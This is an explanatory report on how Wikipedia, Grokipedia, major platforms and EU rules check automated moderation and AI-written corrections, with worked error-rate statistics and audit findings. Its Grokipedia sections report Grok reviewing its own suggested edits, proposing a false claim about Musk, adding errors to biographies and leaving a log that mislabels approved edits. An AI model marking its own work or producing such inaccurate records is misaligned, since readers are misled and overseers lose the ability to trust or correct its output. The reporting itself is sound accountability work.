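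Wrong reverts can discourage editors, an effect this research doesn't measure. Halfaker and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, implicated Wikipedia's strict quality control, including its algorithmic tools, in the falling share of newcomers who stayed. Wikipedia changed in many other ways over the same years, so the study can't isolate the effect of one bot. But a participant in Wikipedia's 2010 trial discussion had already described how discouraging it was to feel like "prey to a machine" and then face an arduous appeal.

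A newer tool, AutoModerator, lets each wiki exempt trusted accounts from automatic reverts and notify users when the tool reverts their edits. Wikis don't have to provide a page for reporting mistakes, though, and when they exempt experienced editors, the remaining mistaken reverts affect newcomers.

### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

Wikipedia is much stricter about AI that writes articles than about bots that revert vandalism. In August 2025 the English edition's volunteers allowed editors to nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion of about a week. In March 2026 they banned using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them to copyedit their own writing and translate articles from other language editions.

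The ban isn't a rejection of all automated writing. In 2002, a bot called rambot turned US census data into articles on most of the country's towns and counties. The articles followed a fixed pattern, so checking the pattern and the data effectively checked thousands of them. A language model can make a different mistake in each article, and a volunteer has to open the sources to find it.

Volunteers and software enforce the rules together. The group WikiProject AI Cleanup has looked for AI-written text since 2023, and a guide lists typical signs, such as citations unrelated to the subject. An edit filter has flagged possible AI text since December 2025 and possible AI-sourced citations since September 2026. The editing program also warns people who paste text containing a chatbot's metadata.

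None of these checks proves who wrote a paragraph. Anyone who retypes the text avoids the paste warning, and some signs on the list, such as frequent dashes, also occur in human writing. The citation check is the most useful, because a source that doesn't support a sentence is a good reason to remove the sentence, whoever wrote it. Volunteers' time is the main limit here too. One article reviewer complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

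### How Grokipedia handles a suggested edit

Grokipedia opened with about 885,000 articles and now has over six million. A reader with an account can highlight a passage, propose a change and add sources. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) describes how each suggestion is first marked "in review", then "approved" or "rejected", and finally "implemented" if Grok makes the change. In the first few months, a decision typically took about three minutes.

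*Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) cites an experienced Wikipedia editor who had submitted over 100 suggestions. She explained that Grokipedia contributors provide sources and try to persuade the AI, because no human editor can make the change.

Grok also suggests edits to Grokipedia, which it then reviews itself. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that by early 2026 Grok made more than three-quarters of all suggestions. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people. In one case, it suggested adding to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's entry that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the edit as too minor.

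Grok both suggests and reviews edits, so a rejection rate of one in three is weak evidence of a careful second review. Approval rates alone can't show how often its decisions are right. On 31 January, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that he had never been mentioned in the Epstein files, although his name appeared several times in the batch released the day before.

### What outsiders found in the articles

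Indicator's *grokipedia cites a nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* found that more than half of Grokipedia's entries largely emulate Wikipedia's, while a smaller group, often on sensitive topics, had been heavily rewritten. According to *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with many references and pages that Wikipedia's volunteers were still editing and reverting. Grok therefore tends to replace ongoing disputes between editors with a single version.

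PolitiFact reviewed Grokipedia entries in November 2025 and found that text added to those copied from Wikipedia often had no source, had a source that didn't support it, or was misleading. The entry on the singer Feist was a copy with one new line, which said her father died in May 2021 and cited a 2017 article.

DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* quotes figures from Indicator showing that nearly 22 percent of the Grokipedia articles relied on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2.0 percent on Wikipedia. If the blacklist is Wikipedia's own, the comparison favours Wikipedia, because its editors try to keep those sources out, but it still shows a real difference in sourcing. DiResta is also an interested party, because her own entry falsely claimed that her research team had censored 22 million tweets.

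A year after Grokipedia's launch, Adair, a journalism teacher who founded PolitiFact, checked its two entries about him (*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, 2026). One merged him with a baseball player and manager of the same name. The other, labeled "fact-checked by Grok", was about the right man but had 32 errors in 5,600 words. Wikipedia's article on him had no errors in 700 words. At Grokipedia's rate, 700 words would contain four errors.

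Grok seemed to have invented only seven of the 32 errors, so a reviewer who checked only for invented facts would miss most of them. One biography can't establish an error rate for six million articles, but the subject of a biography can catch mistakes that an outside reviewer would miss. Adair also credits Grok with finding details and context that Wikipedia lacks, and thinks Wikipedia's editors could use AI for such research.

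### Five months without a reviewer

On 24 April 2026 Grok approved 12 suggested edits to the entry on ChatGPT. Every later suggestion for that page was still "in review" when DiResta and Robertson published their findings in August. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, but when they submitted the simple, well-documented fact that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, that suggestion got stuck too.

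They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision from the previous three months. The backlog stood at 13,002. To see whether Grok was still changing articles without using the queue, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April. None of the article text had changed. Factual updates made up 97 percent of the submissions, and Grok had been approving about three-quarters of those, so spam doesn't explain the halt. xAI gave users no explanation.

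The halt hurt a small group of contributors most. Thirteen people had made 42.6 percent of all human suggestions, nearly 40,000 edits. The halt also affected people who never visit the site, because other AI systems cite Grokipedia. The marketing firm Ahrefs found about 356,000 such citations, compared with roughly 25 million for Wikipedia.

The public log had problems even before the halt. After a mass rewrite on 14 March, many suggestions that Grok had accepted appeared as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found", apparently because the rewrite had removed the passages they were attached to. In the article on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits are now marked as rejected, although their content seems to be in the text. A contributor who relied on the log would think Grok had rejected corrections that it had made.

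Updates resumed in late September. Adair found the 32 errors after that.

### The two designs compared

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reverse an edit | Almost anyone, including a bot's edit | Only Grok, though readers can ask |
| Who is responsible | The account that made the edit and, for a bot, its named operator | The company, with no named editor |
| What history is visible | Past versions, who changed what, and the discussion | Suggestions and decisions, some of them later relabelled |
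| What happens when reviewers stop | Others take over, more slowly | Articles froze for five months |

Wikipedia's bot operators often use pseudonyms, so a "named" operator is one whom other editors know to complain to or block. That is usually enough to stop a faulty bot, but it would be little help to someone who wanted to sue. Grokipedia is run by a company with a known owner, but the Columbia Journalism Review could not reach the company's representatives for comment.

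Outsiders can check less on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia because less of its edit history is visible. Wikipedia's records, like the public data on Community Notes, let anyone follow one account's decisions over time. DiResta and Robertson had to rely partly on archived copies of Grokipedia because the live feed of its edits had disappeared by March.

Wikipedia's design has its own weakness because it relies on people to notice mistakes. If ClueBot NG wrongly reverts an edit to a popular article, another editor may restore it within minutes. On an obscure page, the newcomer who made the edit may be the only person who knows about the mistake, and may leave Wikipedia without correcting it.

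Acting before human review also suits an encyclopedia better than it suits corrections on social media. People read an encyclopedia article over years, so an error that lasts ten minutes reaches a tiny share of its readers. A viral post gets most of its attention within hours, so a false note left up for one of those hours could mislead much of the audience. X therefore has good reason to require approval before publishing notes.

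## Estimating how often the system is wrong

On Wikipedia, anyone can look up a bot's revert and judge it. Large platforms make far too many decisions for people to check each one this way. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci found in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) that eight large platforms reported 630 million decisions to the EU for the second half of 2025. A platform therefore has to estimate how often its system is wrong, usually from a sample.

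### Rechecking a sample of removals

The standard method is to draw a random sample of decisions, have experts judge each one again and calculate the share that were right. Suppose experts recheck 1,000 removals and find 30 mistakes. The estimated error rate is 3 percent, so precision is 97 percent. Another sample would have given a slightly different result, so the platform should also report an interval:

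error rate ± 1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) / sample size)

For an error rate of 3 percent in a sample of 1,000, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000), or 1.1 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 2 to 4 percent. About 95 percent of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. Halving the width takes four times as many labels. Yang and colleagues recommend using this kind of interval to estimate the error rate across all of a team's reviews from a sample.

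The interval accounts only for chance variation in which posts were sampled and assumes that the experts are right. If they wrongly clear 2 percent of the 970 posts that did break a rule, they count about 19 correct decisions as mistakes, in addition to the 30 real ones. The estimate then rises to 4.9 percent, which is outside the original interval.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes much the same method for Facebook and Instagram. Meta sometimes has two people label an item, with a third to settle disagreements, and says it expresses the result as a 95 percent range. Yet Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives no range for its headline precision figures, which were around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June 2026. This means about one in 11 enforcement actions on Facebook was a mistake under Meta's own rules.

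Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) also puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1 percent of all content. This is compatible with a precision of about 91 percent, because precision is a share of removals rather than of all content. If a platform removes 0.8 percent of all posts and 9 percent of those removals are wrong, it wrongly removes 0.07 percent of all posts. The 0.1 percent figure is a poor guide to the quality of enforcement, because Meta removed less than 1 percent of content and the figure would have stayed below 1 percent even if every removal had been a mistake.

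Changes in how reviewers label content can look like changes in the content itself. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram at 0.06 to 0.07 percent in one quarter and 0.09 to 0.11 percent in the next. The ranges don't overlap, but Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work. Meta also disclosed that a bug had more than doubled false positives for a very brief part of the fourth quarter of 2025. A quarterly average can hide such a short increase. If an error rate of 3 percent doubled for three days out of 92, the quarterly average would be only 3.1 percent.

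Outside auditors can check a company's calculations, but this doesn't settle how often its system is wrong. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the auditor accepted that Meta had calculated its metrics according to its stated criteria, but warned that different acceptable techniques can produce materially different results.

### Finding what the system missed

Estimating recall takes a much larger sample. Suppose a platform leaves up ten million posts and one in 1,000 breaks a rule. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten violations. A count of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per 10,000, so the platform could have missed about 5,000 to 18,000 violations. If it correctly removed 20,000 posts, its recall could be anywhere from 53 to 80 percent.

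In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) aim to estimate the rate of missed violations to within a fifth of its true value, with 95 percent confidence. That would take about 96,000 labels in this example.

Some violations are so rare that a day's sample contains none. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (Torabi, 2020) describes a large network where between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the remaining items broke a given rule, and people could label only a few thousand items. Reporting a rate of zero on days when the sample contains no violations would be misleading, so the network reports an upper limit. In a simple version of this calculation, finding no violations among 5,000 posts gives an upper limit of about seven in 10,000.

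### Weighting a sample of risky posts

A platform can find more violations with the same number of labels by sampling more heavily from posts that a classifier considers risky. It then has to correct for having done so. In this invented example, experts label 1,000 posts from each of two groups:

| | Posts left up | Posts sampled | Violations found | Posts each sampled post represents | Estimated violations |
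|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Low risk | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 990 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 51 | | 1,490 |

Violations make up 2.6 percent of the sample but only an estimated 0.15 percent of all posts. Without the weights, the platform would overestimate the share of violations by a factor of about 17. A poor classifier makes the sampling less efficient, but it doesn't bias the weighted estimate, because people still decide which posts break the rules. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, the best method of dividing posts into groups and sampling from them reduced the labelling by up to half.

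In the table, one more violation in the low-risk sample would raise the total by 990, so the estimate depends heavily on a single post. Pinterest's engineers studied this trade-off in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that estimates every day what share of views goes to violating content. The system selects items with a probability that depends on their views multiplied by their risk score, then weights each item by the inverse of that probability. Using risk scores put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as using views alone. In a simulation, moderately favouring risky items narrowed the interval by about 46 percent, but favouring them much more strongly made it 2.9 times as wide as the moderate setting did.

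A language model labels Pinterest's sample, and people check a random part of its work. As with ClueBot NG's reverts, even a low rate of false alarms matters a great deal when violations are rare:

measured rate = share of violations caught × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 1,000 of a million views go to violating content. The model catches 90 percent of these, which gives 900, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,000, which adds about 1,000. The measured rate is 0.19 percent, nearly double the true 0.1 percent. The platform can reverse the calculation if it knows how often the labeller makes each kind of mistake:

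true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (share of violations caught − false alarm rate)

This gives (0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.001. Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected figure and apply the correction when false alarms reach about a tenth of the measured rate. The same arithmetic applies to human labellers.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Appeals look like a cheaper source of evidence, since users pick out the mistakes themselves. But the overturn rate, the share of contested decisions that a platform reverses, depends on who chooses to appeal. Suppose a platform makes a million removals, 30,000 of them wrong, and decides every appeal correctly:

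| | Appealing is difficult | Appealing takes one click |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals appealed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct removals appealed | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Overturn rate | 50% | 10% |
| Error rate | 3% | 3% |

The moderation is equally good in both columns. The overturn rate is lower in the second only because more people contested correct decisions.

In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter, Davy reports in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was wrongly removing more posts, but it doesn't show how many more, because some people and groups are more willing to appeal than others. In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook advised it to publish reversal rates, but not as its only public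 measure of accuracy.

### A minimum number of mistakes

Successful appeals can still prove that a platform missed a target. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, make this argument in a purely theoretical paper from Meta, with no data. Each reversal is a removal that the platform itself has admitted was wrong. Wrong removals that nobody appealed can only add to the total, so the number of reversals is a minimum, whoever chose to appeal. Some reversals may themselves be mistakes, so the full version is:

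wrong removals ≥ reversals × (1 − share of reversals that were mistaken)

In one example, a platform makes one million removals and has promised that no more than 3 percent will be wrong, which allows 30,000 mistakes. It later reverses 47,000 removals, or 4.7 percent. The platform could have met its target only if at least 17,000 of those reversals, about 36.2 percent, were mistaken. It can publish that percentage without measuring how many reversals were actually mistaken, and let readers judge whether it could plausibly have been wrong about more than a third of the appeals it granted.

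The result is also known early, before all the reversals have arrived. The count passes the limit of 30,000 when about 64 percent of them are in, and later reversals can't lower it. If the total were going to reach 150,000, the count would pass the limit after 20 percent.

The argument holds under these conditions:

- Every reversal concerns one of the million removals, and each removal counts once. Counting the reversals recorded in March against the removals made in March doesn't work, because some of those reversals concern removals from February.
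- The second reviewer saw the same evidence and applied the same version of the policy equally strictly. Restoring a post as a goodwill gesture, or because the user supplied new facts, is not an admission that the first decision was wrong.
- The platform set the target before it saw the results, and meant it to apply to this group of removals. A long-run average or an aspiration doesn't count.

Agarwal and colleagues expect mismatched records to be the most likely cause of an apparent breach. For example, a table of restored posts may mix appeals with posts that the platform restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier. They think the mismatch is worth reporting in its own right, because the platform then can't say which decisions its published precision figure covers.

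Requiring identical evidence could exclude many of the most useful appeals, because the count would omit any reversal that depended on context the user added. The minimum would still be valid, but it could be far below the true number of mistakes.

User reports put an upper limit on recall in a similar way. If a platform leaves a post up and then removes it after a report, on the same evidence and under the same rule, the post is a known miss. With 140,000 known misses and at most a million correct removals, recall can't exceed 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7 percent, so the platform has fallen short of a 95 percent target. The million must include everything the platform removed for that kind of violation, including posts removed by another team or program, or the limit will be too low.

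### When the test finds nothing

Passing the test proves nothing about a platform's quality. If a platform reverses 10,000 of a million removals, its error rate could be 1 percent or 20 percent, because nobody has checked the removals that users didn't contest. It could also pass by rejecting more valid appeals. And it can't fail a 3 percent limit if users may appeal only 25,000 of the million removals, because reversals can't exceed 2.5 percent. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such a result as "uninformative" rather than as a pass.

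Comparing the reversals with the platform's own audit, instead of with a target, doesn't solve this. Suppose the true error rate rises to 8 percent, or 80,000 wrong removals, and a sound audit estimates it at 6 to 10 percent. Reversals would contradict the audit only if they exceeded 100,000, the top of that range. Correct reversals can't outnumber wrong removals, so they can't trigger an alarm, however bad the moderation gets, as long as the audit's interval contains the true rate. An alarm would mean that the audit or the records were faulty.

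Some mistakes escape every internal check. Suppose a rule allows people to quote a slur in order to condemn it, but the platform has trained its classifier, appeal reviewers and auditors to treat every slur as a violation. The classifier removes the quotations, the reviewers reject the appeals and the auditors mark the removals as correct. Because they all misread the rule in the same way, measured precision is high and reversals are few. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate. Agarwal and colleagues suggest using more varied evaluators and deliberately difficult test cases, which they say reduce the problem without eliminating it.

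### "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues objected that the Act doesn't specify a metric or who supplies the correct answers, so platforms could choose whichever measure made them look best. As an example, Wei and colleagues built a filter from ten keywords that classified nearly 95 percent of comments correctly but caught only 33 percent of the toxic ones. They argued for reading "accuracy" as precision and recall, partly on the legal grounds that wrong removals interfere with freedom of expression and missed hate speech interferes with the right to non-discrimination.

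The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) went some way towards this. Its templates ask for accuracy, precision and recall, and platforms must describe how they calculated them. But it prescribes no formula and no source of correct answers. In the first reports under these templates, for the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues found figures that are very hard to compare:

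| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Taken literally, the reported figures mean that YouTube's automated systems missed 9,985 of every 10,000 violations in user content, while X's missed about 130. A gap that large is more likely due to different ways of counting than to differences in quality. Facebook's 96 percent precision also differs from the 91 percent that Meta published for mid-2026, but the 91 percent figure is global and isn't limited to automated decisions.

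The regulation requires separate results for each official EU language, because a good average can hide poor performance in a language with few speakers. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and X covered seven of the 24 languages.

Calculating an error rate for a category requires knowing how many removals belong to it, and even that number can be unclear. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) added up the categories in Instagram's first report under the Act, which predates the templates, and got 71.4 million fewer removals than the stated total of 76.3 million. Much of the difference was probably spam, which was not listed separately until the second report.

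Agarwal and colleagues add two complaints about defining accuracy as the share of decisions that a platform did not overturn. First, a platform could raise its accuracy by refusing appeals. In their example, 47,000 reversals would give an accuracy of 95.3 percent, but refusing half of the appeals that led to them would have raised it to 97.7 percent. Second, reversals can't be used to check the accuracy figure because it is calculated from them.

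They also object that the Act doesn't require platforms to set an error limit in advance. Platforms only have to report what happened, so there is no stated limit to compare the reversals with. They propose that platforms publish a limit beforehand for a clearly defined group of decisions, set it independently of appeals, and later publish the reversals and known misses beside it. They concede that a platform could protect itself by choosing a lenient limit, so they would require it to publish the one its managers actually use. This seems a sensible addition to the rules, though a regulator would need access to internal documents to enforce it.

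### Known errors in published notes

The same reasoning could give a minimum number of false Community Notes. A known error would be a note that reached helpful status although it was false at the time, as someone with responsibility for it later admitted. Some of the available records are much better evidence of this than others:

| Record | Is it a known error? |
|---|---|
| The writer deletes the note and admits that it was false | Yes, unless the facts changed after publication |
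| Grok replaces a visible collaborative note as inaccurate | Yes, on the same condition, if a person confirms the mistake |
| The cited source corrects the claim that the note relied on | The note was false, though its writer may not have been able to know |
| Raters mark the note "incorrect" | No, but experts could start with these notes |
| The note loses helpful status | No, because raters may have divided over a true note |
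| The writer deletes the note without explanation | No, because people and software also delete notes for other reasons |

Suppose X published 10,000 notes in a month, and their writers later admitted that 150 had been false from the start. If the admissions were right, at least 1.5 percent of the notes were false. If X had set a limit of 1 percent beforehand, the error rate would have exceeded it unless at least a third of the admissions were mistaken. X's current quotas reward approval by raters, so they don't limit the share of false notes.

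Errors could be common even if writers admit few of them. The Community Writer, X's largest writer, doesn't redraft a note that has reached helpful status, so it has little chance to discover that a visible note is false. Professional fact-checks could reveal errors that no writer admits, as well as misleading posts that have no note. Most of the AFP-checked X posts that Mantzarlis examined had no note, so anyone who accepts AFP's verdicts can count them as misses. But AFP chose those posts, so they can't be used to estimate recall.

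Only an expert check of randomly chosen notes would give an actual error rate. A thousand notes would be enough to tell a rate of 3 percent from one of 10 percent. Comparing the error rates of AI and human writers could take many more. If 3 percent of one group's notes were false and 4 percent of the other's, experts would need to check about 5,300 from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

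## Records that let outsiders reconstruct a decision

An expert who rechecks a removal or a note needs to know what input the software received, which rule or source it used and who approved the result. An audit trail is a stored record that lets an outsider work this out. EU law requires platforms to keep several partial records of moderation, and X publishes a much fuller record of Community Notes, but an outsider still couldn't trace every mistake in an AI-written correction.

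### The EU's layers of record

Under the Digital Services Act, the statement of reasons a user receives for a removal or other restriction also goes, without personal data, into the European Commission's public database. In the 180 days to September 2026, 367 platforms filed 3.8 billion statements and marked 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated.

The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes the other layers of transparency. The largest platforms publish a transparency report with totals every six months, and since July 2025 they have had to use a common machine-readable template. Once a year an independent auditor checks whether each platform complies with the Act, and the platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. Researchers can also apply to see internal data. A national regulator vets them, and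 they must belong to a research institution and publish their results free of charge.

### One statement of reasons

Suppose a platform's software removes the old flood video because it breaks a rule against misleading media. Using the fields in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the statement in the database might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content |
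| Ground | Incompatible with the platform's terms |
| Rule | Misleading media, section 4 |
| Explanation | The video shows an event from another time and place |
| Facts relied on | The video matches one uploaded in 2023 |
| Content type | Video |
| Category | Other violation of the provider's terms |
| Countries | All EU members |
| Date of post, date of decision | 3 June 2026, 3 June 2026 |
| What prompted the decision | The platform's own initiative |
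| Automated detection | Yes |
| Automated decision | Fully |
| Reference | A code unique to this statement |

The platform has to fill in all of these fields. It can also add the language or a keyword such as "misinformation". The field for the facts holds up to 5,000 characters, but a platform can enter the same sentence for millions of removals.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database leaves out the video and the options for redress, which the user's own copy must include. The form also has no field for the classifier's version or score, a reviewer's name or reasoning, or the result of an appeal. An outsider can therefore read that software removed a video as misleading, but can't watch the video to judge whether the removal was right. The Commission points researchers who need the content to the procedure for accessing internal data.

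Platforms can select "Labelled content" as a restriction, so a statement can cover a label such as "altered video". But the statement has no separate field for the label's wording, which is the part that could be false.

### Two records of the same decisions

The totals in a platform's report should match the statements it filed. The Commission gave the two records the same categories partly so that people could check this, as it explained in the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Trujillo and colleagues ran the check on the eight social media platforms in their study, using the reports and the 630 million statements for the second half of 2025. These are the decisions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own terms, in millions:

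| Platform | Statements in the database | Decisions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| X | None | 20.87 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |

YouTube's report and the database show nearly the same number of decisions on advertisements, but the report shows more than 170 times as many decisions on user content as the database does. Snapchat's report shows 2,961 decisions that followed a notice of illegal content, while the database shows 1.76 million.

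The records also conflict on what counts as automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X made practically all of those decisions on the day the content appeared. Pinterest marked 99 percent of its decisions as partly automated, but its report attributes a very high share to software alone.

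Unclear definitions may explain some of this. Suppose a reviewer decides that a picture breaks a rule, and software then removes 10,000 copies of it. One team could reasonably count 10,000 fully automated decisions, and another could count 10,000 partly automated ones. Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define the terms more precisely. Until it does, the 43 percent figure for the whole database mainly shows how platforms classify their decisions.

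Some platforms also file statements too late to help anyone following events as they happen. The Act requires platforms to file "without undue delay". X's median delay was 30.9 days, and it filed nothing on 52 days. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, while LinkedIn and Snapchat filed every day with almost no delay.

The comparison can't show which record is right. Platforms may count differently in the two places, and a decision missing from both would go unnoticed. Trujillo and colleagues also suggest having software check each report against the template before publication. This would catch mistakes such as TikTok's use of country codes for seven languages, but not a wrong total.

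### What the auditors concluded

An auditor with access to a platform's internal logs could find out which record is right. But in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined the first 19 audits under the Act and found that few auditors had systematically compared the reports with the database. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, concluded that X complied with its duty to file statements. But according to Trujillo and colleagues, X has filed statements only about illegal content since the database opened, and none about decisions based on its own rules.

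Where auditors tested the published figures, they found problems that no outsider could have seen. Zalando's auditor applied the company's own method to its internal data and got results that differed from the published figures. LinkedIn had no inventory of the systems that produced its report, so its auditor could not conclude whether the report was accurate.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the 23 audits of the second round. KPMG sells such audits, so it has an interest in how useful they look. Nineteen of the 23 ended in a negative overall opinion. That sounds worse than it is, because only 6 percent of the opinions on individual duties were negative, down from 11 percent the year before. The results for moderation were mixed:

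| Duty | Negative opinions, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people who reported content what the platform decided | 15% | 43% |
| Telling users the outcome of a complaint | 15% | 24% |
| Giving priority to notices from officially approved "trusted flaggers" | 0% | 23% |
| Giving users a statement of reasons | 26% | 5% |
| Filing statements in the database | 26% | 14% |

Auditors gave fewer negative opinions on statements of reasons, but they wrote that many statements lacked a legal reference, information about automation or the options for redress. They also found duplicate and missing filings in the database. The overall 6 percent excludes duties on which auditors gave no opinion, and these were often the ones under investigation.

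### When the audited company pays

The platform chooses and pays its auditor, so the Act tries to limit the pressure this creates. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, link its fee to the result, or audit the platform for more than ten years in a row. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, still objects that large accounting firms often lack expertise in human rights and answer mainly to their shareholders. Before the Act became law, *Taming the Few* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2021) had called for safeguards against "audit capture", in which auditors come to serve the companies they check.

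X's change of auditor lends this worry some support. FTI, the previous auditor, had criticised how X assessed and reduced the risks its service creates. X declined to follow the recommendations, citing an open Commission investigation and uncertainty about the law, and then replaced FTI with BDO. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, points out that BDO belongs to an industry group whose guidance is to withhold many opinions on duties under investigation, and that BDO did so. The number of negative opinions on X's individual duties fell from nine to none. X may have fixed some of the problems, but readers can't tell whether it did where the auditor withheld an opinion.

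Auditors defend leaving some duties out of their audits by saying that the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) finds no basis for this practice in the Act. In Facebook's first audit, the accounting firm EY used this argument to avoid auditing the duties to give users statements of reasons and to file those statements.

Holznagel also criticises the standard EY applied. EY repeated the wording of the Act, added Meta's own definitions where Meta had them, and agreed in its contract not to interpret the law. For example, Facebook defines "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours, so EY tested Facebook against a deadline that Facebook had set. Publishing the 72-hour figure is still useful, because users and regulators can now argue about whether it is reasonable. EY and other large firms also gave no opinion on how the platforms'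 algorithms are designed or operate, so outsiders can't learn from their audits why a classifier removed a post.

Companies pay for their financial audits too, so payment alone doesn't make an audit worthless. But financial auditors follow standards developed over decades, while platform auditors have had to improvise theirs. The Commission could limit their discretion by requiring a fixed test. Each auditor would draw a random sample of decisions from the platform's internal log, look for each one in the database, and check that the report counts it in the right category. This test would probably have exposed the gap in X's filings in the first year.

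### What Community Notes leaves open

Outsiders can test far more of Community Notes, because X publishes the notes, the coded ratings, the scoring code and the history of each note's status. With these records, Nudo and colleagues reran the program without some raters, and Laprevotte replayed past decisions under a different rule. The EU's public records would not allow outsiders to test a moderation classifier in the same way.

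Miller and colleagues also released the Community Writer's code under a licence that allows reuse, including the code for training the model that discards unpromising posts. But X keeps the training of CN Grok private, and other operators of AI note writers don't have to publish any code. Drafts that the filters reject never become notes, so they don't appear in the public note data. The people behind the rater codes stay anonymous.

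The post can also disappear. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which a note raised by 103 percent the odds that an author would delete a misleading post. An outsider who has only the note may then be unable to tell whether it described the post's claim fairly.

Meta's version is more closed. Researchers without access to its data can collect the notes that appear, as Mantzarlis did, but they can't see the votes or the notes that failed. Outsiders therefore can't check Meta's 6 percent figure for the share of notes it publishes.

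### A record for one correction

An adequate record for an AI-written correction would contain the following:

| What to store | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|
| The post as it stood, with pictures or video and any later edits | Whether the note answered what the author actually claimed |
| The model, its version, the prompt and the search tools | Whether the same system still makes the same mistake |
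| Each source as the software retrieved it, with the time | Whether the source supported the note at that moment |
| Rejected drafts and the filters' scores | Whether the software had a better answer and discarded it |
| Every published version | Which revision introduced an error |
| Ratings, with times and reasons | What raters could have known when they voted |
| Status changes and the version of the scoring code | Why the note appeared or disappeared |
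| The reason for withdrawal | Whether the note was false, outdated or merely unpopular |
| The operator responsible | Who has to answer for the error and fix the system |

A record needs more than the model's name, because a company can update a model without renaming it. It also has to include both the prompt and the model's response, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

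In a hypothetical case, a user posts that a city has told residents of its northern district to boil their tap water. The claim is true, but an AI-written note contradicts it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:30 | The city warns residents by text message |
| 09:10 | The user posts the claim |
| 09:40 | The software opens the city's web page, which lists no warnings and was last updated the day before |
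| 09:41 | It writes two drafts, and a filter rejects the one that mentions the date of the update |
| 10:05 | The city adds the warning to its page |
| 11:20 | The note reaches helpful status with 12 ratings, eight of them cast after 10:05 |
| 14:30 | The operator deletes the note |

Someone who follows the note's link that afternoon will find the warning and conclude that the software misread the page. The saved copy shows that the software read the page correctly, but that the page was out of date. The drafts show that the software had mentioned the date in one draft, but a filter selected one without it. The operator should therefore fix the filter, and replacing the model might not help.

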